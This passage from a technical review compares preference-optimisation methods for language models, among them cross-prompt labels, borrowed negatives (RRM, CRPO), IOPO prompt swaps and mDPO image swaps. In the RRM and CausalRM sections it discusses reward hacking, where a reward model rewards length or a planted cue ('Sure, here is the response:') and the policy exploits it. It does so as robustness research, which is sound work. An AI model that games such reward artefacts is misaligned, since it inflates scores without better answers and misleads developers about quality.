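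In the example above, cross-prompt labels lose their advantage if k falls by about 30 percent. Bansal and colleagues' results on summaries suggest a drop at least that large. The theory predicts that agreement in the example will rise from 64 to 70 percent, but agreement among their human judges fell from 69 to 62 percent. On dialogue, agreement stayed about the same, though the theory predicts a rise there too if some prompts got better answers than others. These results are the only direct evidence here from people, and they count against the theory. They don't refute it, because agreement is not the same as accuracy and can be affected by how ties are treated.

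### What the reward-model experiments tested

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with simulated judges. They scored every answer with existing reward models, which they call golden reward models, and generated labels that were correct with probability σ(k × g). Three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning, wrote ten answers to each of about 42,000 training prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets. The researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 labels, either all same-prompt or all cross-prompt. They then used each small reward model to choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt and measured how much the golden score improved.

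Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels chose better answers on both datasets. The labels helped even though the task, choosing among 500 answers to one prompt, does not require comparing answers to different prompts.

Cross-prompt comparisons helped more when the answers to the same prompt were close in quality, as two artificial settings show. In the first, the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Training on them often gave reward models that barely improved the choice of answers, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. In the second, the pairs consisted of the best and the worst answer, and the advantage of cross-prompt labels largely vanished. The first setting is nearer to ordinary practice, because two answers picked at random were on average about as close as the two middle-ranked ones. A developer who can obtain more varied answers to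 each prompt would have less reason to compare across prompts.

These experiments cannot show whether people judge well across prompts, because the simulation assumes that they do. A golden reward model scores every answer on a single scale, and the chance of an error depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, as in the theorem. The scale is also questionable, because developers usually train such reward models on same-prompt pairs, which do not determine how high one prompt's rewards should be relative to another's. A simulated verdict that an answer about dogs beats one about chili may therefore be an accident of the golden model's training. Such verdicts are still consistent enough for another network to learn to reproduce them, which is all the experiment required.

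Accurate labels can also carry little information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such labels to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result is certain and reveals little about the strength of either player. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins, and to the squared difference between the answers' features. As the gap between the answers' rewards widens, the label becomes more reliable, but p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the rewards are equal to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Beyond some point, a wider gap therefore makes the comparison less informative.

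This follow-up tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, again with simulated judges. Allowing cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases. The rule that benefited most picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict with the current reward model. These pairs have small predicted gaps, so wider gaps probably don't explain the benefit. A better explanation may be that cross-prompt pairs differ more in their features, which gives the reward model more varied examples to learn from. If so, cross-prompt comparisons could be useful even when the labels are no more accurate.

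Research with human judges has advanced less. Bansal and colleagues' 2,000 comparisons from 2024 may still be the largest published set of human judgements of this kind.

### Pairs without a common standard

Some pairs are hard to compare. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe, which the model should answer, and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, which it should refuse. A judge who sees a good recipe next to a proper refusal may prefer the recipe because it is more helpful, or the refusal because more was at stake, but neither preference is much evidence of how well the model answered.

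Training on such a verdict could do harm. If judges usually prefer the recipe, the JPO loss makes the refusal less likely, even though it was the correct answer. The model could also reduce the loss by making the wifi prompt less likely, which would be harmless, but the comparison gives it no reason to do that instead. Similarly, a reward model can learn to give low scores either to wifi prompts or to refusals, and only same-prompt pairs in which a refusal is preferred to compliance can show which is right. Cross-prompt labels therefore seem safer as a supplement to ordinary pairs than as a replacement.

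Bansal and colleagues suggest choosing pairs with similar prompts. Shen and colleagues' defence of cross-prompt labels is also strongest for such pairs. They point out that answers should remain comparable when a prompt is reworded slightly without changing its meaning, and they concede that rewards might change too abruptly between prompts for what is learned from one to apply to the next. But similar prompts tend to have similar average rewards, so filtering by similarity would also remove some of the wide reward gaps on which the accuracy theorem depends. The best pairs would have prompts that call for the same kind of answer but differ in difficulty, such as requests to summarise a simple post and a confusing one. However, human agreement fell most on summaries, so a shared task is not enough to make the comparison easy.

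### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking judges a different question. They argue that a model often cannot improve on every prompt at once. In one of their DPO runs, 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss had fallen. Choosing the best model then requires knowing which improvements matter most. Correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than fixing a spelling mistake, but ordinary preference data counts each as one win.

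They prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from same-prompt rankings alone. Two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt, and so produce identical ranking data, but still want different models because one cares more about medical questions and the other about style. The missing information is the size of the reward differences within each prompt compared with those on other prompts. The level of the rewards on each prompt doesn't affect the choice of model, here or in DPO.

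Rankings across prompts could partly show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose A beats B on one prompt and C beats D on another. If a judge ranks all four as A, C, D, B, the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, it doesn't show which gap is larger. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof covers only same-prompt rankings, so it doesn't rule out learning from rankings across prompts.

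They chose instead to ask directly for the size of each gap. Judges saw two answers to one prompt and stated how much they would hypothetically pay for the better one. Five judges made more than 25,000 such judgements in total, and reported that each took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. In place of the DPO loss, training minimises the squared difference between the margin and the stated amount, w:

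loss = ( β × log-ratio of the better answer − β × log-ratio of the other answer − w )²

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the prompt constant cancels. The method thus uses information about the relative importance of prompts without comparing answers to different prompts.

The clearest result comes from a small experiment in which judges compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They stated their amounts for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 such cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. Training a full Mistral-7B model on the real judgements gave less certain gains. On held-out pairs, the new loss favoured the better answer 51.6 percent of the time, about the same as DPO's 51.1 percent. When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, the figures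 were 56.7 percent for the new loss and 52.8 percent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the model trained with the new loss won 5.9 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, and the DPO model won 3.8 percent. That lead of 2.1 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, given the benchmark's 500 prompts.

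## Borrowing answers from other prompts as negative examples

Several training methods take an answer written for one prompt, treat it as an answer to a second prompt, and mark it as worse than the answer written for that prompt. A good answer about dogs is hard to compare with a good answer about chili, but it is clearly no use to somebody who asked for a chili recipe, so nobody has to be paid to judge it. These borrowed negatives also cost nothing to collect, since any dataset with more than one prompt already contains them.

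The loss evaluates both answers under the same prompt, so the prompt constant cancels, as in DPO. But a model may learn little from rejecting an answer that is far off topic.

### Learning to use the prompt

Suppose a batch contains a question about the boiling point of ethanol and another about the causes of the First World War, each with a good answer. Training makes the ethanol answer more likely after the ethanol question and less likely after the history question, and does the opposite with the history answer. At the start, when all margins are zero, the upward and downward pushes on each answer are equally strong, so making an answer more likely after every prompt does not lower the loss. To lower it, the model has to connect each answer with its own question.

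If the chosen answers in a dataset of ordinary pairs tend to be long, a model can lower its loss by preferring long answers whatever the prompt. Borrowed negatives balance this by using the same long answers as losing answers, but only if each answer serves as a borrowed negative as often as it serves as a chosen answer. Borrowing only the dataset's rejected answers would still let the model learn whatever those answers have in common.

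Relevance is only part of quality, though. An answer that gives ethanol's boiling point as 90 °C (it is about 78 °C) is relevant but wrong, and using a paragraph about the First World War as a negative example will not teach a model to avoid that error. Developers therefore tend to combine borrowed negatives with other comparisons.

### The causal argument behind RRM

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used borrowed answers to train a "robust reward model". They wanted to stop reward models from relying on artefacts, which are features of the answers that affect the preference regardless of the prompt. Length is the best-known example, and others are bold type, emoji and stock openings. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 80 percent of a dataset's pairs, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens. A language model trained to maximise that reward model's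 score will write longer answers without writing better ones, which is a form of reward hacking.

Their argument uses a causal graph in which the preference can depend on two quantities. One, S, measures how much better the first answer serves the prompt than the second. The other, A, measures the difference in artefacts and doesn't depend on the prompt. In simplified form,

log-odds that the first answer wins = b × S + c × A

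The developer wants a reward model with c = 0. But if A always equals S, then b = 1 with c = 0 gives the same predictions as b = 0 with c = 1. The developer then can't tell from ordinary pairs, however many there are, whether judges care about quality or length.

This is an extreme case. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, about 60 percent of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones, so the chosen answer was often not the longer one. Ordinary pairs might also correctly show that judges like long answers for their own sake. In that case, borrowed answers go beyond resolving an ambiguity and impose the developer's rule that only the fit between prompt and answer should count.

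### Fourteen extra pairs for each original

For each example in the dataset, Liu and colleagues drew two others at random by shuffling the data twice. The three examples together have six answers, which form 15 pairs under the first example's prompt.

| Answers compared under one prompt | Pairs per example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own chosen and rejected answers | 1 | As in the dataset |
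| One of the prompt's own answers and one borrowed answer | 8 | The prompt's own answer wins |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

Even the prompt's own rejected answer is ranked above every borrowed one. Liu and colleagues assume that the rejected answer is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. Some of the tied pairs had a winner under their original prompt, so the reward model is trained on examples where the ranking of the same two answers depends on the prompt.

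This makes an artefact a less reliable sign of the winner. In the full set, a chosen answer wins five comparisons, one against the rejected answer to the same prompt and four against borrowed answers, and loses four in which it is the borrowed answer. A feature that occurs only in chosen answers therefore marks the winner in about 56 percent of the decided comparisons, down from 100 percent in the original data.

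Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a reward model trained on these pairs has no causal link from artefacts to preferences, but this conclusion is too strong. A network could learn to prefer the relevant answer when only one is relevant, call a tie when neither is, and prefer the longer answer when both belong to the prompt. This rule fits all 14 extra pairs but keeps the length bias in that last case, which is the only one where developers use a reward model. The extra pairs make length a less useful shortcut overall, but only experiments can show whether a network stops using it.

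The experiments started from about 700,000 preference pairs and Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The reward model takes a prompt and two answers, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. Its probability of outputting "A" is the predicted preference for A. It doesn't score the answers separately, so no prompt constant arises.

The extra pairs would have numbered almost 10 million, and Liu and colleagues expected most to be too easy to be useful for training. So they first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the extra pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which was 1 or 0 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, so about 1.7 million extra pairs must have passed this filter, roughly a third of those the model checked.

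### What RRM gained

On RewardBench, RRM was more accurate than the ordinary reward model overall, but not in every category.

| Category | Ordinary reward model, accuracy (%) | RRM, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The 14-point gain on Chat Hard accounts for almost all of the improvement in the average, since the changes in the other three categories nearly cancel out. Chat Hard suits the method because many of its rejected answers respond to a similar but different instruction, like difficult borrowed negatives. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average rose by only 1.2 points, again mainly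 because of Chat Hard.

They then used the reward models to improve a language model, Gemma-2-9b-it, in two ways. In best-of-64 sampling, Gemma generated 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. For DPO, Gemma generated five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, and the reward model selected the best and the worst as a preference pair. So the borrowed answers trained only the reward model, and DPO used ordinary same-prompt pairs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

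| Reward model and use | Win rate corrected for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

For DPO, the corrected win rate rose by 19 points, but the raw win rate rose by only 2.2, which is less than one standard error of the difference. The judge rated the two models' answers about equally, although RRM's were almost 30 percent shorter. That is an improvement if the aim is to remove a length bias, but it is much less than a 19-point improvement in quality. In best-of-64 sampling, the raw win rate rose by 5.4 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so RRM probably also chose better answers there.

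ODIN achieved most of RRM's improvement by correcting only for length. It scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10. DPO with ODIN reached 8.39, compared with 8.31 for DPO with RRM and 7.27 for DPO with the ordinary reward model. RRM's advantage over ODIN is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which artefact to remove.

Leaving out the ties made no clear difference to any of these results. The effect therefore came from the pairs in which a prompt's own answer beats a borrowed one, particularly those that the first reward model had ranked incorrectly or with low confidence.

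Some features that don't depend on the prompt, such as safety, should still affect which answer is preferred, and Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of RRM. If a prompt's rejected answer is dangerous, RRM still labels it as better than every borrowed answer, and it labels a safe and an unsafe answer as tied when both are borrowed. Accuracy on safety didn't fall in either model, but they suggest using a separate safety model to filter the extra pairs.

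### Planting a false clue

Liu and colleagues tested a deliberate artefact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10 percent of the chosen answers in the training data. The phrase had nothing to do with quality, but it appeared only in chosen answers. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. Gemma then wrote 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, and the researchers added the phrase to a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of them. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest.

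If the phrase had no effect on a reward model's scores, the model would pick answers containing it about as often as the researchers had added it. If the phrase outweighed everything else, the model would pick an answer containing it whenever there was one. When 5 percent of answers have the phrase, it appears in at least one of 8 answers for 34 percent of prompts, and in at least one of 64 for 96 percent, so a large pool makes even a rare artefact easy to exploit. Liu and colleagues' graphs, which don't give exact figures, show that RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. A second test, with bold type and an emoji, had a similar outcome.

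Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used the same phrase in a harsher test. For training, they added it to 80 percent of the chosen and 20 percent of the rejected answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one 94 percent of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30 percent of all answers. Exactly one answer had it in 42 percent of test pairs, and in those pairs the phrase did not indicate which answer was better.

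An ordinary reward model trained on clean data judged 70.6 percent of pairs correctly. If it chose by the phrase alone whenever only one answer contained it, its accuracy would fall to about 62 percent. The ordinary model trained on the altered data scored 59.2 percent, so it apparently relied on the phrase almost completely. Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, scored 70.6 percent, 1.7 points below its score with clean data. CausalRM uses no borrowed answers. It splits the network's representation of a prompt and answer into two parts, computes the reward from one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts preferences.

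They also tested ODIN, which scored 66.7 percent. They cite RRM but did not include it in the comparison. Adding all of RRM's extra pairs to their training data would lower the phrase's success as a clue from 94 to about 56 percent, so RRM might have done well too. It is still unclear whether borrowed answers work better than more recent ways of removing artefacts.

### Batch negatives

A language model can also learn from borrowed answers without a reward model. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried this alongside three other sources of negatives in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Their method has the same name as Xu and colleagues' CPO, but it keeps the reference model, needs no preference labels, and compares the correct answer with many negatives at once. The correct answer is the text in the dataset.

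Let s_k be β times the log-ratio of answer k to the prompt, with the correct answer as number 1. For K answers in total,

loss = −log [ exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)) ]

With K = 2, this is the DPO loss. All K answers belong to one prompt, so restoring the prompt constant would multiply the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same Z(x)^β, which cancels.

Feng and colleagues made their negatives in four ways:

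- Batch negatives are the correct answers to the other prompts in the batch.
- Sampled negatives are answers that the model itself writes to the prompt.
- Corrupted negatives are copies of the correct answer in which the model has replaced 15 percent of the tokens, each independently of the others.
- Truncated negatives are correct answers that stop at a random point.

They also tried a version of the loss that ranks negatives higher the closer their embeddings are to that of the correct answer. A borrowed answer on a related subject should then score above one on an unrelated subject.

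The main experiment used OpenLLaMA-3B and Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. GPT-3.5 compared the model's answers with the correct ones on 1,000 test prompts. The mixed set had three batch, five corrupted and three truncated negatives for each prompt.

| Training | Steps | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 200 | 50.5 |
| Sampled negatives, unranked | 200 | 56.0 |
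| Sampled negatives, ranked | 200 | 64.3 |
| Next-token prediction | 1,000 | 52.2 |
| DPO, one unhelpful answer written by GPT-3.5 | 1,000 | 55.5 |
| Mixed negatives, unranked | 1,000 | 57.6 |
| Mixed negatives, ranked | 1,000 | 60.8 |

Sampled negatives gave the best result in a fifth of the training steps. Their 3.5-point lead over the mixed set is uncertain, at 1.6 standard errors. Ranking mattered at least as much as the source of the negatives. Without it, sampled negatives were no better than DPO with a single unhelpful answer. On the older GPT2-XL, ranked sampled negatives scored 50.6 percent, the ranked mixed set 47.6 and next-token prediction 47.1, so the mixed set showed no clear gain over next-token prediction.

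These figures don't isolate the effect of batch negatives. Feng and colleagues also ran a shorter comparison in which each prompt had four negatives of a single kind. They found that batch and truncated negatives did about equally well and slightly better than corrupted ones, but did not report the win rates.

Feng and colleagues used batch negatives alone in one other experiment, in which OpenLLaMA-3B continued Wikipedia text from the first 15 percent of each passage. The win rate was 45.5 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for next-token prediction. They then averaged the parameters of the two models. With a weight of 90 percent on the model trained by next-token prediction, the win rate was 53.8 percent. They report this as an improvement of 3 points, but it is the best of several mixtures and only about 1.3 standard errors above next-token prediction if they again used 1,000 prompts.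 Even without averaging, batch negatives raised the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text as a whole resembles human text, from 0.524 to 0.610.

### When a borrowed negative is too easy

An off-topic answer affects a reward model and DPO in different ways. A reward model scores each answer directly. If it already gives a 99 percent probability that the ethanol answer is better than the paragraph on the First World War, the weight on the update is 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Such pairs mainly waste computation, and RRM's filter removes them.

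DPO measures both answers against the reference model, so its margin starts at zero even when the rejected answer is absurd. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the ethanol answer a log-probability of −40 and the history paragraph one of −600. CPO's comparison term has no reference model, so its margin is already 56 and the pair has almost no effect on that term's gradient. In DPO, the weight on the first update is 0.5, the same as for two answers of nearly equal quality. The weight falls to 0.05 only when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 29. Lowering the paragraph's log-probability from −600 to −629 would be enough, a change no user would notice.

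Any useful effect must therefore come from other changes in the network, which can also be harmful. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, most of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely. This is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable, and borrowed negatives are an extreme case.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any reasonable language model can tell real text from noise. They see the reference model as the solution because the trained model must then make the distinction better than before. Easy negatives therefore still contribute to the loss, but that doesn't make them informative. Their β of 5 may have limited the damage. With 11 negatives, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios reduces the total weight on the negatives from 0.92 to 0.07, so training soon stops lowering their probability.

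Other evidence also suggests that negatives work better when the model might plausibly produce them. Xu and colleagues got worse translations when they replaced real flawed translations with randomly damaged ones, and sampled negatives performed best in Feng and colleagues' main experiment. The obvious way to make borrowed answers more difficult negatives is to take them from similar prompts. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, tried something close to this with language models that recommend books, music and games.

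In their task, the prompt lists what a user has chosen before, and the model must name the next item. Each user gets a few randomly drawn wrong items as negatives, and similar users in the same batch share theirs. On the book dataset, sharing raised the proportion of correct first choices from 67.3 to 74.6 percent, and on the music dataset from 65.5 to 69.6. When each user started with one negative and had 11 after sharing, the method still beat an earlier one that used 15 random negatives. It did no better when each user started with three and had 33 after sharing.

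Ding and colleagues reuse the probability that the model gave each item under the other user's prompt, because scoring every item under every user's prompt would take a separate pass through the model for each combination. This makes the method a cross-prompt comparison like those in RPO, so the items are not true borrowed negatives. The ablation removes all sharing at once, so it can't separate the benefit of similar users from the benefit of having more negatives.

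Harder negatives are also more likely to be mislabelled. An answer to "How do I boil an egg?" is also a good answer to "What is the best way to boil eggs?", but a rule that treats every borrowed answer as wrong would train the model to reject it. Random draws from 700,000 pairs seldom produce such a match, but a search for similar prompts would produce many. A good borrowed negative would come from a prompt similar enough to make the answer plausible but different enough to make it wrong. Ding and colleagues address mislabelling by requiring a smaller margin when a separate recommender suggests that the user might like the supposedly wrong item. Using a fixed margin instead lowered scores by about 2 percentage points on both datasets.

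### Answers to a translated prompt

When the answer to an English prompt is used as a negative example for the prompt's Korean translation, the content fits and only the language is wrong. Models trained mainly on English sometimes make this mistake, replying in English to questions in other languages.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, use such answers in a method called Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). They took 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and had a version of GPT-5 translate them into each of five languages. Each translated prompt then has four answers, which CRPO ranks in this order:

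1. the chosen answer in the prompt's language
2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the prompt's language
4. the rejected answer in English

The borrowed good English answer therefore ranks below the good Korean one but above the bad Korean one. It is the negative in one comparison and the positive in two others. The loss is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for all six pairs, plus a likelihood term on the top answer. The weights depend on the answers' ranks. All the answers are scored as responses to the translated prompt, so the prompt constant cancels in every comparison.

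Lee and colleagues compared CRPO with two other methods. SFT+DPO uses ordinary pairs in which both answers are in the prompt's language. CLO, an earlier method, treats the answer in the prompt's language as chosen and the English one as rejected, so the English answer is a plain borrowed negative. The figures below are Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rates on a translated AlpacaEval against the same model with only supervised fine-tuning.

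| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+DPO | 60.24 | 59.24 | 64.97 | 46.23 | 34.77 |
| CLO | 58.70 | 52.42 | 53.94 | 43.78 | 35.67 |
| CRPO | 62.45 | 67.97 | 68.45 | 61.84 | 53.86 |

With 805 prompts, the standard error of a difference is about 2.4 points. CRPO's lead in Chinese could be chance, but its leads in Indonesian, Swahili and Bengali are too large for that. CRPO had the highest win rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and model, while CLO beat SFT+DPO in only three. These models therefore learned less from pairs in which an answer was rejected for its language alone than from ordinary pairs. This may be because the language of an answer is easy to recognise, often from the first word, so a model can tell the two answers apart without learning much about what makes the content good.

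The experiment doesn't show how much of CRPO's gain comes from the English answers. CRPO also makes six comparisons per prompt, more than the other methods, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a ranking of four answers in the same language. The weights matter, because when all six pairs counted equally, performance dropped noticeably and the model became more inclined to answer in English. The shift towards English may occur because the good English answer wins two of its three comparisons, so with equal weights the first updates make it more likely overall.

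## Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

A prompt swap, unlike a borrowed negative, keeps the answer the same and changes the prompt. The model is trained to score the answer higher under a prompt it fits than under one it doesn't. This is meant to make the model use a detail of the prompt that it can ignore when trained on ordinary pairs, such as one requirement among several or the contents of a photograph.

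Prompt swaps also give the most direct evidence on whether omitting the prompt constant does harm. The constant does not cancel in a single swap, and several teams have compared single-swap losses with versions where it cancels.

### Two recipes and one changed requirement

Suppose prompt 1 asks for a dinner recipe that takes under 30 minutes and contains no nuts. Prompt 2 is identical except that it says "no dairy" instead of "no nuts". Answer 1 is a recipe for pasta in a cream sauce, and answer 2 is a recipe for a cashew stir-fry. Both recipes are quick and clearly written, but each breaks the dietary restriction in the other prompt.

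An ordinary pair for prompt 1 might compare the pasta recipe with a muddled one that takes two hours. A model can learn to rank that pair correctly from clarity or cooking time, without using the word "nuts". A prompt swap uses the same pasta recipe for both prompts, so clarity and cooking time are equal. A model that ignores the last requirement gives the recipe the same score both times, so the margin stays at zero.

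With a single swap, the model can still take a shortcut by making both recipes less likely under prompt 2. Adding the reverse swap removes this shortcut, because the stir-fry must then score higher under prompt 2 than under prompt 1.

### The IOPO loss

*IOPO* (Input-Output Preference Optimization; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines prompt swaps with same-prompt comparisons, using all four combinations of two prompts and two answers. L12 is the log-ratio of answer 2 under prompt 1, and the other three log-ratios are named the same way.

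| | Answer 1 (pasta) | Answer 2 (stir-fry) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (no nuts) | L11, matched | L12, mismatched |
| Prompt 2 (no dairy) | L21, mismatched | L22, matched |

IOPO puts the two matched combinations in one group and the two mismatched ones in another. It defines a group's reward as the sum of its members' rewards and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the groups:

P(matched group preferred) = σ( r(x1, y1) + r(x2, y2) − r(x1, y2) − r(x2, y1) )

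Each reward equals β times the log-ratio plus β log Z for its prompt. The constants therefore contribute

β × [ log Z(x1) + log Z(x2) − log Z(x1) − log Z(x2) ] = 0

Each prompt occurs once in the matched group and once in the mismatched group, so its constant cancels however different the two prompts are. What remains is

margin = β × (L11 + L22 − L12 − L21)

Zhang and colleagues print the loss in a longer form, in which the margin is half the sum of four comparisons:

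| Comparison | What changes | Constant left out |
|---|---|---|
| β(L11 − L12) | The answer, under prompt 1 | None |
| β(L11 − L21) | The prompt, for answer 1 | β(log Z(x1) − log Z(x2)) |
| β(L22 − L21) | The answer, under prompt 2 | None |
| β(L22 − L12) | The prompt, for answer 2 | β(log Z(x2) − log Z(x1)) |

The printed loss is exact. Each of the two prompt swaps leaves out a constant, but the two constants are equal and opposite, so they cancel because all four comparisons are inside one sigmoid. Every log-ratio occurs twice in the sum, and the factor of one half restores the margin above.

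Zhang and colleagues also suggest a simplified version that saves memory. It keeps only the first two comparisons, without the factor of one half, so the term β(log Z(x1) − log Z(x2)) remains. They report that it still beat DPO by 2.03 points on average, a margin only 0.48 points smaller than the full loss achieved.

### What the prompt swaps add to the loss

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss another consequence of the algebra. The two same-prompt comparisons add up to the whole margin, and so do the two prompt swaps, so adding the swaps and halving the total leaves the margin unchanged. IOPO therefore amounts to two DPO comparisons in which each prompt's answer is the rejected answer to the other prompt. It differs from ordinary DPO on those two pairs only in that both margins share one sigmoid.

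At the start of training, this makes no difference to the direction of the update, but later it changes the weights. Suppose the model favours the pasta whatever the prompt, so the margin is 3 under prompt 1 and −1 under prompt 2. Two separate DPO losses would weight these comparisons at 0.05 and 0.73, and training would concentrate on the prompt that the model gets wrong. IOPO adds the margins to get 2 and gives both comparisons a weight of 0.12, so it does much less than the separate losses to correct a general preference for one of the answers.

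But the shared sigmoid can be an advantage when only one of the two comparisons is valid. The way Zhang and colleagues built their data makes this likely. They started from about 119,000 instructions with an average of 4.4 requirements each. For each instruction, they gave Qwen2-72B-Instruct a randomly chosen command to add, delete or revise requirements so that the existing answer would no longer comply. The model then wrote an answer to the new instruction, graded that answer, and checked whether the four combinations of instruction and answer made sense. Only answers with full marks stayed in the dataset.

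Revising a requirement can make each prompt's answer wrong for the other prompt, as with the nuts and the dairy, but adding one usually can't. If prompt 2 asks for a recipe with no nuts and no dairy, a correct answer to it is also a correct answer to prompt 1. If a requirement is deleted, the original answer still meets all the others, so it is also a correct answer to prompt 2. The final check may have removed some of these cases, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many.

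In such a one-sided case, the correct margin under one of the prompts is close to zero. A separate DPO loss would keep pushing that margin up, while IOPO's pressure on both margins fades once the other margin is large. Nobody appears to have tested whether this difference matters in practice.

### Results against DPO

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the DPO baseline, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote a deliberately worse answer to each instruction. The table shows strict accuracy on IFEval's 541 prompts and the average of all eight measures from four tests. "Same-prompt comparisons" and "prompt swaps" use IOPO's data, but with a separate sigmoid for each comparison.

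| Training | Qwen2-7B: IFEval | Qwen2-7B: average | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 58.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Same-prompt comparisons | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Prompt swaps | 55.1 | 64.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

IOPO beats DPO on IFEval by 7.2 and 6.7 points, and each lead is about 2.5 standard errors if the results are independent. On the 842 multi-requirement instructions in Zhang and colleagues' own test, its leads of 1.7 and 1.5 points are small enough to be due to chance.

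Ordinary same-prompt comparisons on IOPO's pairs produced a little under half of the average gain over DPO, so that part came from the data alone. The remaining 1.5 and 1.4 points can come only from the shared sigmoid or from chance variation between runs. IOPO beat the same-prompt version on all eight measures for both models, which suggests the effect is real, though several of the measures grade the same answers and so aren't independent evidence. IOPO also used twice the memory of DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26.

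The results in the prompt-swap row are relevant to the omitted constants, which no longer cancel when the sigmoids are separate. This version still beat DPO on average for both models and scored within 0.6 points of the same-prompt version.

Later methods also change the prompt, but without comparing scores across prompts. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* starts from two answers that meet different requirements. It reverses each requirement that the first answer failed, for example from "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words", so that this answer meets them all. It then compares both answers under the rewritten prompt, and repeats the process for the second answer. As in IOPO, which answer wins depends on the prompt, but each comparison uses a single prompt, so the constant cancels. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat DPO by 2.5 points on Multi-IF,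 a test of following instructions over several turns. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) alters instructions only to produce rejected answers to the original instruction.

### When the image changes

Models that take images often describe things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. One cause is that they rely on what is common in text. A model asked for the colour of a London bus may answer "Red" without using the photograph. Ordinary preference pairs don't necessarily correct this, because a model can often identify the better answer from its wording alone.

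The method mDPO, which Wang, Zhou and others published in 2024, adds an image swap to ordinary DPO. The question x and the correct answer y stay the same, while a damaged copy m′, for example a cropped one, replaces the original image m:

loss = −log σ( β × log-ratio of y given m and x − β × log-ratio of y given m′ and x )

It also includes an anchor term, −log σ(β × log-ratio of the chosen answer), which helps keep the chosen answer at least as likely as it is under the reference model.

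Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image-swap loss leaves out the difference between the two images' constants. The correct margin is u + c, where u is the margin that mDPO computes and

c = β log Z(m, x) − β log Z(m′, x)

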